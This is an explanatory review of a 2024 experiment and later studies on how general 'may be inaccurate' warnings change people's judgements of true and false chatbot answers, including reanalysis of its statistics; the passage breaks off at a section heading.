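# How warning labels affect people's judgement of AI hallucinations (Nahar et al., 2024)

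## General warnings and what earlier research predicted

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar et al., 2024) asked 419 people to judge true and false answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. About half of them saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. They rated the false answers as less accurate, and pressed "dislike" on them more often, than people who did not see the warning. The two groups did not differ detectably in their ratings of the true answers or in how often they pressed "like" or "share".

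Several of the best-known chatbots carry warnings of this sort. When Nahar and colleagues ran their experiment, there was little research on how such warnings affect readers' judgement of a chatbot's answers. Most of the evidence came from studies of false news on social media, which supported two different predictions.

### Hallucinations and the warnings about them

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement in a language model's output. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations, and references to nonexistent studies as typical cases. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, opens with an example from February 2025, when the AI summary in Google's search results presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Human misinformation usually comes from a person with a motive or a mistaken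 belief, and Shao distinguishes hallucinations from it because they have no such author. Nahar and colleagues use the term a little loosely, since they asked the model to write the false answers in their 2024 experiment.

A chatbot's maker cannot easily label only the false answers, because a language model produces them as fluently as true ones. It builds a reply by predicting which words are likely to come next, and OpenAI's privacy policy, as it stood in March 2026, acknowledges that the likeliest words "may not be the most factually accurate" (ConductAtlas, *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*). The tone of an answer doesn't show whether it is true either, and OpenAI's help page warns that "Confidence isn't reliability". To label the false answers, the maker would need a checker more reliable than the model itself on any question a user might type, and would do better to use such a checker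 to correct the answers than to label them.

Partial remedies exist. Chatbots can search the web and cite what they find, though OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* cautions that an answer with sources may still misquote them or mix up their details. The Decoder reported early signs that models are getting better at showing uncertainty and at declining questions they cannot answer confidently. Neither remedy catches every error. A chatbot's maker knows that some answers will be wrong but not which ones, so a general warning is only a notice that any answer may be wrong.

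Nahar and colleagues modelled their warning on the one that ChatGPT carried in September 2023: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". More recent wording is blunter and usually adds an instruction:

- **ChatGPT:** OpenAI's help page, as of October 2026, has "Please check important information."
- **Gemini:** A screenshot from January 2025 in Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of interface-design guidance, shows "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Google's terms of service for Gemini still gave users much the same advice in May 2026, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *AI Output Accuracy Disclaimer*.
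- **Copilot:** Microsoft's terms of use, dated October 2025, include "It can make mistakes, and it may not work as intended", as TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs* reported. This is legal text, which a user may never open.

In November 2025, Google was also testing a much larger notice beneath its AI search summaries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). It read "Double-check important information" and replaced a small "Check important info" that had been there in April. Unlike the 2023 wording, which only informs the reader, the newer notices include a request to check the answer against another source. Results from an experiment with the older wording may therefore not apply to them.

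A general warning also differs from a label that reveals only that AI made something. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) separate labels about process (how someone made the content) from labels about harm (whether it might mislead). They tested both on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. So readers take "AI made this" as a hint about truth, though a weaker one. That hint can mislead them. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which an AI label on news headlines made people rate them as less accurate, whether or not they were true, because people assumed that AI had fabricated the whole story. Someone using a chatbot already knows that a machine is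 answering, so a process label would add nothing, while a general warning at least adds a claim about accuracy.

### Two things a warning could do

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot how many bones an adult human has and when the Eiffel Tower opened. The chatbot answers 206, which is right, and 1899, which is ten years too late. The reader rates each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), first without a warning and then with one. The ratings below are invented.

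| | True answer (206 bones) | False answer (1899) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Warning, better discernment | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Warning, blanket scepticism | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Discernment is how well a reader tells true answers from false ones, and the gap between the two ratings is a simple measure of it. In the second row, the warning has made the reader examine the answers more closely and rate the wrong date lower. The last row shows blanket scepticism, where the reader believes all the answers less, including the true ones, and is no better at telling them apart. A warning may also have a mixed effect, where both ratings fall but the false answer's rating falls further.

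The false answer scores 2.5 under either outcome, so measuring belief only in false content makes blanket scepticism look like a success. An experiment that measures only belief in true content can show that this belief fell, but not whether belief in false content fell even more.

A general warning does more harm when more of the answers are true. If 90 answers in 100 are correct, a warning that lowers every rating by half a point improves ten judgements and worsens ninety. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (van der Meer et al., 2023) makes this argument about news. It cites estimates that misinformation makes up less than one percent of what people consume, and a simulation in which small gains in acceptance of reliable news did more good than reductions in acceptance of false news.

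### The case for optimism

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed research on the labels that platforms put on posts fact-checkers have judged inaccurate. They concluded that these labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, and generally work across party lines. They also concluded that the size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content it is attached to.

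The same two researchers ran 21 experiments of their own in 2021 and 2022, with 14,133 people in the United States. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises them. Participants read true and false headlines. In ten experiments they were asked how accurate the headlines were, and in eleven how likely they were to share them. The treatment group saw warning labels on most of the false headlines, and the control group saw none. The labels cut belief in the false headlines by 27.6% relative to the control group, and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels cut belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

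These effects are sizeable and come from a large body of data, but every label tested pointed to a particular false item. Older research on memory suggests that this matters a good deal. In those experiments, people witness an event and later encounter misleading details about it. A meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, described in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025), found that warnings protected people's memories better when they identified the misleading details. General warnings about false news had been studied much less. *Debriefing works* (2023) noted that governments and social media companies favour them because they are cheap and easy, but described "a stark lack of research" on whether they work.

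### The case for worry

Van der Meer and colleagues started from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something triggers suspicion. They thought constant talk of misinformation might do so. In January 2022 they recruited 1,305 adults in the United States and assigned each to read one of several texts: a false article, the same article followed by a fact-check, a warning that misinformation is everywhere, a media-literacy message explaining that it is fairly rare, or, as a control, an article about the restoration of a painting. Everyone then rated the credibility of four true news items from 0 to 100.

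People who had read the warning rated the true items as less credible than the control group did. The fact-check had no such effect. Readers of the media-literacy message trusted the true items more than readers of the warning did, but no more than the control group did. The average rating of the true items across all groups was 55.73, so people believed accurate news only moderately.

This is evidence of harm to true content, but it cannot establish blanket scepticism in the full sense, because the experiment contained no false items to rate. Van der Meer and colleagues left them out on purpose, since an even mix of true and false headlines would look nothing like a real news diet and the false ones might have aroused suspicion by themselves. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the warning would have lowered ratings of false items even more steeply.

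An earlier experiment by Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), reported in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested both a general warning and tags on individual headlines with 2,994 people in May 2017. The warning gave tips for spotting false stories, resembled one that Facebook had placed at the top of its news feed, and appeared once, before the headlines. All participants except a control group, which saw no headlines in advance, then rated six false and three true political headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

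The general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true headlines by 0.12. The gap between true and false headlines therefore shrank by 0.04, which is too little to distinguish from no change, given standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two estimates. This is close to blanket scepticism, though very mild. The tags lowered ratings of the false headlines that carried them by much more, 0.24 points for "Disputed" and 0.34 for "Rated false", and neither had a measurable effect on the true headlines.

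The result depends heavily on which true headlines were used, because there were only three. One of them, "Trump questions why U.S. Civil War had to happen", sounds made up, so a reader made wary by the warning could reasonably have rated it as less accurate. The warning's negative effect on true headlines also disappeared among people who saw "Rated false" tags on some of the other headlines. Perhaps the tags directed their suspicion towards the tagged headlines, but Clayton and colleagues did not test that explanation.

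### Why chatbot answers were still an open question

The fact-checking results transfer poorly to general warnings because a fact-checker's label contains the verdict. A reader who sees "Rated false" needs some trust in whoever did the rating, but no knowledge of the subject. With a general warning, readers can judge more accurately only if they notice something wrong in the answer itself. Someone who has no idea when the Eiffel Tower opened may mark down the correct number of bones along with the incorrect date. Clayton and colleagues also describe an "implied truth" effect, in which false headlines without a label look more accurate because others have one. A general warning avoids this risk because it appears on every answer.

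The worrying results also have limits. Van der Meer and colleagues had people spend at least 30 seconds on an article about a threat to the whole information environment. A chatbot's notice is one line long, concerns a single source, and sits beside the answer the reader is judging. It might do less damage because it is so slight, or more because it is repeated every time.

News is also often partisan, whereas questions such as how many bones are in a skeleton rarely are. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, people who approved of Donald Trump rated false pro-Trump headlines 0.64 points higher than people who disapproved of him, a difference about eight times the effect of the general warning. But the warning's effect did not differ measurably between the two groups, which weakens this objection.

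Nahar and colleagues cited both Martel and Rand's review and the experiment by van der Meer and colleagues, and designed a study that could distinguish the two outcomes. It used true and false answers to the same questions, avoided politics and religion, and showed the warned group a warning beside every answer. They asked how accurate untrained readers judge a model's true and false answers to be, and whether that judgement changes with the severity of the falsehood and the presence of a warning. They also asked whether the same two factors change how readers engage with the answers by pressing like, dislike or share.

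## The 2024 experiment and its results

Nahar and colleagues prepared three answers to each of 54 questions: a correct one (genuine), a subtly false one (minor hallucination) and a conspicuously false one (major hallucination).

### The questions and answers

The experiment took its questions from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, chosen because some people would answer them falsely due to a mistaken belief. A reader who holds that belief may therefore doubt the correct answer and find a false one familiar.

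Nahar and colleagues use Napoleon's height as an example. The three versions of an answer might run as follows (the wording is illustrative, not the experiment's own):

- **Genuine answer:** Napoleon was about 5 feet 7 inches tall, an ordinary height for a man of his time.
- **Minor hallucination:** Napoleon was about 5 feet 4 inches tall, a little short for a man of his time.
- **Major hallucination:** Napoleon was about 6 feet 8 inches tall and towered over his generals.

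Someone who has heard that Napoleon was tiny might well prefer the second version to the first. The third version contradicts both the popular belief and the truth, so a reader can reject it without knowing Napoleon's actual height.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, a model that then powered ChatGPT, to generate all three versions, and explicitly prompted it to produce the false ones. This let them control how wrong each answer was, which they could not have done by collecting a model's spontaneous mistakes.

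The researchers then checked that the genuine answers were correct and used two language models to confirm that the false answers differed from them. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports a follow-up experiment, describes this kind of check in detail. In that study, the researchers first checked the genuine answers against reliable sources and confirmed that the hallucinations were false, both by hand. They then tested for entailment, by which they mean that two answers to the same question are consistent with each other. Two models compared each hallucination with the genuine answer, and the researchers kept a question only if both models agreed that neither of its hallucinations entailed the genuine answer.

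The entailment test is useful because two answers can share most of their words and still disagree about the key fact. However, failing the test does not prove that an answer is false. A correct answer would fail if the genuine answer were wrong, and a true statement would fail if it left out Napoleon's height. The comparison between models therefore depends on someone having checked the facts first.

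### What the participants did

Nahar and colleagues recruited 507 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They excluded 88 (about 17%), which left 419 people, with 212 in the warning group and 207 in the control group.

Each participant saw 18 answers in random order, six of each kind, so two-thirds of the answers were false. The warning group saw the warning on every answer, including the genuine ones, and the control group never saw it. According to the study's ethics statement, the researchers told all participants that the answers could include hallucinations, so the warning may have reminded the warning group of this more than it told them something new.

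Each person judged all three kinds of answer, so the researchers could compare how the same reader treated true and false ones. They could also compare readers who saw the warning with readers who did not. Each person was in only one of these two groups, so having seen the warning earlier could not affect anyone's ratings without it.

Participants could like, dislike or share an answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The order matters because being asked about accuracy can change what people share. The researchers cited Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), which examines how drawing people's attention to accuracy can improve what they share. If the rating had come first, it might have acted as such a prompt, making the reactions a weaker guide to how people behave when nobody has asked them about accuracy.

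This precaution works better for the first answer than for the other seventeen. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes experiments in which people rated the accuracy of a single politically neutral headline and then shared relatively less false news. By the second answer in the 2024 experiment, people in both groups had already made a similar rating, so even the control group, which saw no warning, was regularly reminded to think about accuracy.

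### Accuracy ratings and detection

The experiment measured the same judgements in two ways. Perceived accuracy is the average rating. The detection rate is the share of answers that people judged correctly, by rating a genuine answer 4 or 5 or a hallucination 1 or 2. A rating of 3 never counts as correct.

| Answer type | Perceived accuracy: control | Perceived accuracy: warning | Detection rate: control | Detection rate: warning |
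|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Nahar and colleagues report the control group's ratings of genuine answers and minor hallucinations as 3.978 and 3.287 in their main text, but as 3.97 and 3.27 in their full table of results. The differences are too small to change the findings.

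Even without a warning, people could tell the three kinds of answer apart to some extent. The control group rated genuine answers highest and major hallucinations lowest. But their average rating for minor hallucinations was above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so they leaned slightly towards believing them. They correctly identified only about a quarter of the minor hallucinations.

The warning lowered the average rating of minor hallucinations by 0.16 points and of major hallucinations by 0.26. The average for genuine answers rose by 0.02, which is not a detectable change. Detection rates rose by 6.5 percentage points for minor hallucinations and 9.0 for major ones. With the warning, a typical reader caught about one more of the twelve hallucinations.

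In statistics, this pattern is called an interaction, because the effect of one thing (the warning) depends on another (whether the answer is true). If the warning had lowered all ratings equally, there would be no interaction. The warning lowered ratings by about 0.13 points on average across the three kinds of answer, but that figure is misleading because ratings of genuine answers did not fall.

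To test for interactions, the researchers used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected by chance. They then tested for differences between the two groups on particular kinds of answer. The warned group rated hallucinations significantly lower than the control group did, while the groups' ratings of genuine answers did not differ significantly, a pattern consistent with better discernment. With the warning, the gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap between genuine answers and major hallucinations grew from 1.42 to 1.70.

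Warned readers still missed most of the subtle errors. They rated more than two-thirds of the minor hallucinations 3 or higher, and their average rating was slightly above the midpoint. Even with a warning, someone who doesn't know Napoleon's height has little way to tell that a plausible figure is false.

The 2025 follow-up had similar results. It tested whether web search results help people spot hallucinations, and its control group of 191 people saw answers without search results. They rated genuine answers at 3.98, minor hallucinations at 3.66 and major hallucinations at 3.01. They were also less confident when rating minor hallucinations (3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5) than major ones (3.74). Across the whole experiment, people who enjoy analytical thinking gave major hallucinations lower ratings than others did, but they did no better on the minor ones. A warning can only motivate people,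 and Nahar and colleagues suggest that detecting subtle errors also takes ability.

The follow-up's control group gave genuine answers the same average rating as the 2024 control group did, but it rated minor hallucinations 0.37 points higher and major ones 0.45 points higher. Both differences are larger than the effect of the warning. The follow-up used newer models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1), which may have written more convincing falsehoods. It also used different participants and showed each of them nine answers instead of 18, so the comparison does not establish what raised the ratings. It does suggest that how well a model writes a false answer can matter more than whether a warning appears beside it.

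### Likes, dislikes and shares

Reactions broadly followed the accuracy ratings. People liked and shared genuine answers most and major hallucinations least, and the order was reversed for dislikes.

Of these reactions, the warning changed only dislikes, which rose from 27 per 100 answers in the control group to 31 in the warning group. The increase was confined to hallucinations, so dislikes show the same kind of interaction as the accuracy ratings. Because a third of the answers were genuine, the overall figures understate the change for hallucinations. If dislikes of genuine answers stayed level, dislikes of hallucinations rose by about 6 per 100.

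Dislikes went up with the warning, while likes, shares and the overall rate of reacting, which combines all three, showed no significant change. Because dislikes are a form of engagement, it is wrong to summarise the experiment by saying that the warning "reduced engagement".

Warned readers doubted the false answers more but, surprisingly, did not share them detectably less. Nahar and colleagues explain this with research on social media, including *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook et al., 2020), which found that people often fail to consider accuracy when deciding what to share. On this account, a reader can doubt an answer when asked about it and still share it, because the decision to share depends on something else, such as whether the answer is interesting.

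A rival explanation is that people knowingly share false content, perhaps to provoke others. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes a way to decide between the two explanations. Reminding people about accuracy should make them more selective if they share false content because they forget about accuracy, but should make little difference if they share it knowingly. The experiments in the paper support the explanation that people forget.

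That evidence comes from news headlines, and it does not fit the 2024 result well. A warning about inaccurate information also reminds people to think about accuracy, so if inattention were the whole explanation, the warned group should have shared fewer hallucinations, but it did not. The repeated accuracy ratings may have reminded the control group too, leaving less inattention for the warning to correct.

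A simpler explanation is that the warning had only a modest effect on belief. The control group's average ratings of genuine answers and major hallucinations were 1.42 points apart. The warning moved the rating of major hallucinations by 0.26 points, less than a fifth of that gap. Even if people's likes and shares depended entirely on how accurate they thought an answer was, a shift that small might change them too little for the experiment to detect.

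The warning may have affected dislikes more clearly than likes because a dislike is a more direct judgement of accuracy. A reader who notices a false date has an obvious reason to press "dislike", whereas a reader who doesn't press "like" could be doubtful, bored or not bothering to respond.

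## What the experiment can and cannot show

Nahar and colleagues found that the warning did not significantly change how readers rated genuine answers. It may have had no effect on those ratings, or an effect too small to detect. Even a small loss of trust matters when most answers are genuine. We can estimate how large an undetected loss could be from the published averages and test statistics. The calculations in this section are not in the 2024 paper, but they all start from its figures.

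### The possible loss of trust in true answers

The control group rated genuine answers 3.978 on average and the warning group rated them 4.00, a difference of 0.022 in the warning's favour. The researchers report F = 0.181 for this comparison. F compares the difference between groups with the variation expected by chance. With two groups, its square root (0.425) is the number of standard errors between the averages, so one standard error is about 0.022 / 0.425, or 0.052. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends about two standard errors either side of the difference, from -0.08 to +0.12 points. Rounding in the published averages could move either limit by up to 0.03.

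Falls as large as those for minor and major hallucinations (0.16 and 0.26 points) are well outside the interval, so the data are strong evidence against pure blanket scepticism. They are also evidence against a loss as large as the one Clayton and colleagues found for true headlines, which was 0.12 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.16 on a five-point scale.

The experiment rules out a large loss of trust in genuine answers but not a small one. A loss of 0.05 points would fit the data comfortably. If the true loss were 0.08 points, the gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations would have widened by only 0.08 points instead of the observed 0.18.

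### Better discernment or a stricter standard

A wider gap between average ratings does not prove that readers got better at telling true from false. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example from essay marking. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he lowered his marks from an average of about 70% towards 62% to match local practice. He now required better work for a given mark, though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

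Readers can shift their standards when rating answers, and this can change the gap between average ratings as well as the averages themselves. Higham and colleagues modelled readers who rated true and false news from 1 to 7, keeping their ability to tell the two apart constant. The gap between the average ratings was 1.00 when these readers used the whole scale, 1.18 when they became stricter, and 2.18 when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

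Signal detection theory separates discernment ("sensitivity") from the tendency to believe or doubt everything ("response bias"). Counting correct answers mixes the two. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), compares how often readers accept genuine answers with how often they accept hallucinations. Here, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as accepting an answer. Each acceptance rate is converted into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and d′ is the position for genuine answers minus the position for hallucinations. Without the warning, readers accepted 72.5% of genuine answers (0.60) and about half of the minor hallucinations (0.01), which gives a d′ of 0.59. A d′ of zero would mean that readers could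 not tell the two apart.

| | Control | Warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Genuine answers accepted | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Minor hallucinations accepted | about 50% | about 46% |
| Major hallucinations accepted | about 27% | about 23% |
| d′, genuine against minor | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| d′, genuine against major | 1.20 | 1.33 |

Sensitivity was higher with the warning for both kinds of hallucination. A reader choosing between a genuine answer and a minor hallucination would pick the genuine one 66% of the time without the warning (d′ = 0.59) and 69% of the time with it (d′ = 0.69). For a major hallucination, the figures would be 80% and 83%.

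A stricter standard alone would not have produced this pattern. If the warning had only made readers stricter, so that they accepted 46% of minor hallucinations instead of 50%, they would also have accepted about 69% of genuine answers, rather than the 72.1% they did accept.

The improvement is still uncertain. The percentages pool everyone's judgements, so proper error bars can't be calculated without each person's own ratings. A crude check that treats every judgement as independent gives a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08 for each increase in d′, so increases of 0.10 and 0.13 could be due to chance. The d′ measure also assumes that the bell curves for true and false answers are equally wide. Higham and colleagues recommend a measure that uses every point on the rating scale and is largely unaffected by how strict readers are, which could be calculated from the individual ratings.

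Detection of major hallucinations rose by 9.0 percentage points, but acceptance fell by only about 4.6. The rest of the rise reflects fewer ratings of 3, which suggests that about half of the improvement came from unsure readers making up their minds. For minor hallucinations, the share was about a third.

### When most answers are true

Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, which made a warning unusually useful. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 950 true and 50 containing minor hallucinations, and that readers judge them as the participants did.

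| | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor hallucinations rejected (of 50) | 13 | 16 | +3 |
| Genuine answers accepted (of 950) | 689 | 685 | -4 |

The loss in the second row comes from the observed fall in acceptance of genuine answers, from 72.5% to 72.1%. Each group judged about 1,250 genuine answers, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of two points, and this fall of 0.4 points may well be chance. Average ratings of the same answers rose slightly. The true loss could therefore be zero, or several times larger than four answers. Even a loss far too small for the experiment to detect could cancel the benefit.

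With these figures, the warning breaks even when about 6% of answers are false. Error rates measured in practice fall on both sides of that line, depending on the task:

- **Clinical advice:** *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%.
- **Clinical notes:** Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged 44% of these serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. A low rate per sentence can still mean a high rate per document: if errors occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.
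- **Everyday chats:** *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 exchanges. At that rate, the warning would add about 20 rejections of false answers per 1,000 and cost about three acceptances of true ones.

This tally gives every mistake equal weight, though some do more harm than others. A reader who doubts a true answer may lose only the minute it takes to look it up, whereas one who believes a false drug dose could be harmed. Where false answers are dangerous and checking is quick, a warning may be worthwhile even if it reduces the total number of correct judgements.

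### Limits of the design

Both groups learned during the consent process that the texts might contain hallucinations, so the experiment may understate how a warning affects someone who has never heard of the problem. Such people may be fairly rare by now, though. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants already knew the concept, so an informed control group is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary users.

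**Accuracy questions.** Participants rated every answer for accuracy, which hardly anyone does when using a chatbot, and this probably made both groups more critical than usual. People outside the experiment may therefore miss even more minor hallucinations than the control group, which failed to reject three-quarters of them. The ratings also show only what people thought of the answers, not how much the answers influenced them. In an experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that explicit labels on a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

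Nahar and colleagues used deliberately written errors, a choice they defend in an appendix. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a model's spontaneous errors are subtle and how often they are conspicuous. If most are subtle, the results for minor hallucinations are the better guide to ordinary use, and the warning helped least with those.

Participants saw 18 answers in one session, while a regular user may see the same notice thousands of times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how people who repeatedly see similar warnings come to treat them as background text, and a warning cannot work if people no longer notice it. *The Transparency Trap* also raises the possibility that readers take an admission such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, so a warning could increase trust. The 2024 results show no sign of this, since ratings of hallucinations fell, but one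 session cannot show what happens after months of use.

All the participants were Americans recruited online. Paid participants may read short texts more carefully than someone using a chatbot in a hurry, and readers in other countries may trust chatbots more or less to begin with.

Nahar and colleagues put the detection rate expected from guessing at 40%, because two of the five possible ratings count as correct. The control group detected only 25.3% of minor hallucinations, which makes readers look worse than random. This is partly because a rating of 3, "unsure", counts as a miss, although it is a sensible response from someone who doesn't know the answer. About 24% of the control group's ratings of minor hallucinations were 3s. Leaving them out raises the detection rate to about 34%, but guessing between the four remaining ratings would be right half the time. Readers still fall short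 of that because they lean towards believing what they read.

### Whether newer models' errors are harder to spot

GPT-3.5 was already an old model by the end of 2024. Based on research with GPT-2, a model from 2019, Nahar and colleagues expected that errors from newer models would be no harder to spot. But newer models' hallucinations received higher ratings in their own follow-up experiment, which gives some reason to doubt this.

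*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared successive models up to GPT-4. Early models often failed to give a usable answer, which was easy for readers to notice. Later models were right more often, but when they failed, they tended to give plausible wrong answers. The researchers also asked people to judge whether models' outputs were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, and they did not reject more of them as the questions got harder, even though they could tell which questions were hard. Only easy additions and many of the anagrams came close to being safe, meaning that the model made few errors and people missed few of them. Answers to both are easy to check, for example by seeing whether the letters of an anagram match.

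Studies of how people recognise errors suggest the same. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, more than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. That clue becomes less useful as models write better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations can hide factual mistakes from people evaluating a model's output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that professionals miss them too, giving the example of *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality that went to print with several invented or misattributed quotations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found invented references in papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025. But such cases may be better evidence that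 nobody checked than that nobody could have spotted the errors.

A recent experiment had a much more encouraging result. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had made without being asked to when describing pictures. Each of 27 people looked at a picture for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and then judged whether the two matched. They were right in 84% of 120 trials. But they had just seen the evidence they needed, whereas a reader in the 2024 experiment had to know Napoleon's height already. The high score is therefore little evidence that people can spot a newer model's errors from the text alone.

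Zhu and colleagues also recorded the participants' electrical brain activity. False words that people went on to identify produced stronger responses within about a fifth of a second, but false words that they missed did not. The researchers interpret these responses as a sign of early attention. This suggests that readers often fail to notice a convincing error, rather than noticing it and deciding to trust it anyway.

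The evidence since 2024 mostly suggests that newer models' errors are harder to spot, at least when readers have nothing to check an answer against. None of these studies repeated the warning experiment with a newer model, so the size of the warning's effect on how people judge today's errors is unknown.

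## Later experiments on beliefs and decisions

Several later experiments tested whether a general warning changes people's conclusions or decisions, which the accuracy ratings in the 2024 study could not show. Most found no clear effect, though few were large enough to rule out a modest one.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on gaps between doubting an AI's answer and acting on that doubt. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). For example, a pupil may doubt a chatbot's false claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 but copy it anyway because looking it up is a nuisance. The review also separates attempted from successful verification,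 because a pupil who does look up the date may land on a page with the same mistake.

The table covers 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Six also examine verification and only two examine scepticism, so researchers have mostly had to guess at people's doubt from their decisions. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but "show the weakest and most mixed effects".

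Only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning, so the verdict rests on little evidence. The review's 48 references also omit the 2024 experiment, which measured doubt directly through accuracy ratings. Including it would have made warnings look more effective at raising doubt, but would not have changed the verdict on verification or reliance, which the experiment did not measure.

### General warnings and decisions

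Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other one, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group saw a prominent warning with the feedback that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

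Students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59. With a baseline of 15.3%, that corresponds to a switching rate of about 8% to 32% with the warning. The warning could therefore have halved the rate or doubled it, so the word "fail" in the paper's title is stronger than the data support.

The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was neither right nor wrong. The experiment can show how much students deferred to ChatGPT, but not whether the warning protected them from bad advice. Students gave the advice about half as much weight as people gave advice in earlier research, and Kiyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that the warning could hardly reduce it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group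 explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of the unwarned group. This could mean that the warning made them think harder, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

The same warning had no detectable effect in an experiment where the AI's text was clearly misleading. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, they split 603 American adults between six conditions. One group read the article with ChatGPT named as its author, and another read the same article followed by ChatGPT's disclaimer. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated how much they agreed with seven statements about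 the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

The article swayed readers with or without the disclaimer. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect on readers' reasoning as if it had one. For trust, they were only about 1.6 times as likely, which is much weaker evidence. The experiment had only about 100 people in each group, so it would probably have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation.

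A third group first read a 174-word passage on why AI systems produce biased or invented claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as before. Spearing and colleagues suspect that these readers had become warier but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

Their second experiment, with 620 people, partly supports that explanation. After the article, some readers saw a correction stating that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarising criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by about a third of a standard deviation. When it was combined with a passage about AI's weaknesses, the researchers could not detect a difference between readers' views and those of people who had never seen the misleading article. However, the correction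 alone was not detectably more effective than the passage alone. Neither experiment included an accurate article on the same subject, so they cannot show whether any of these measures improved discernment.

### Less overreliance or better-placed reliance

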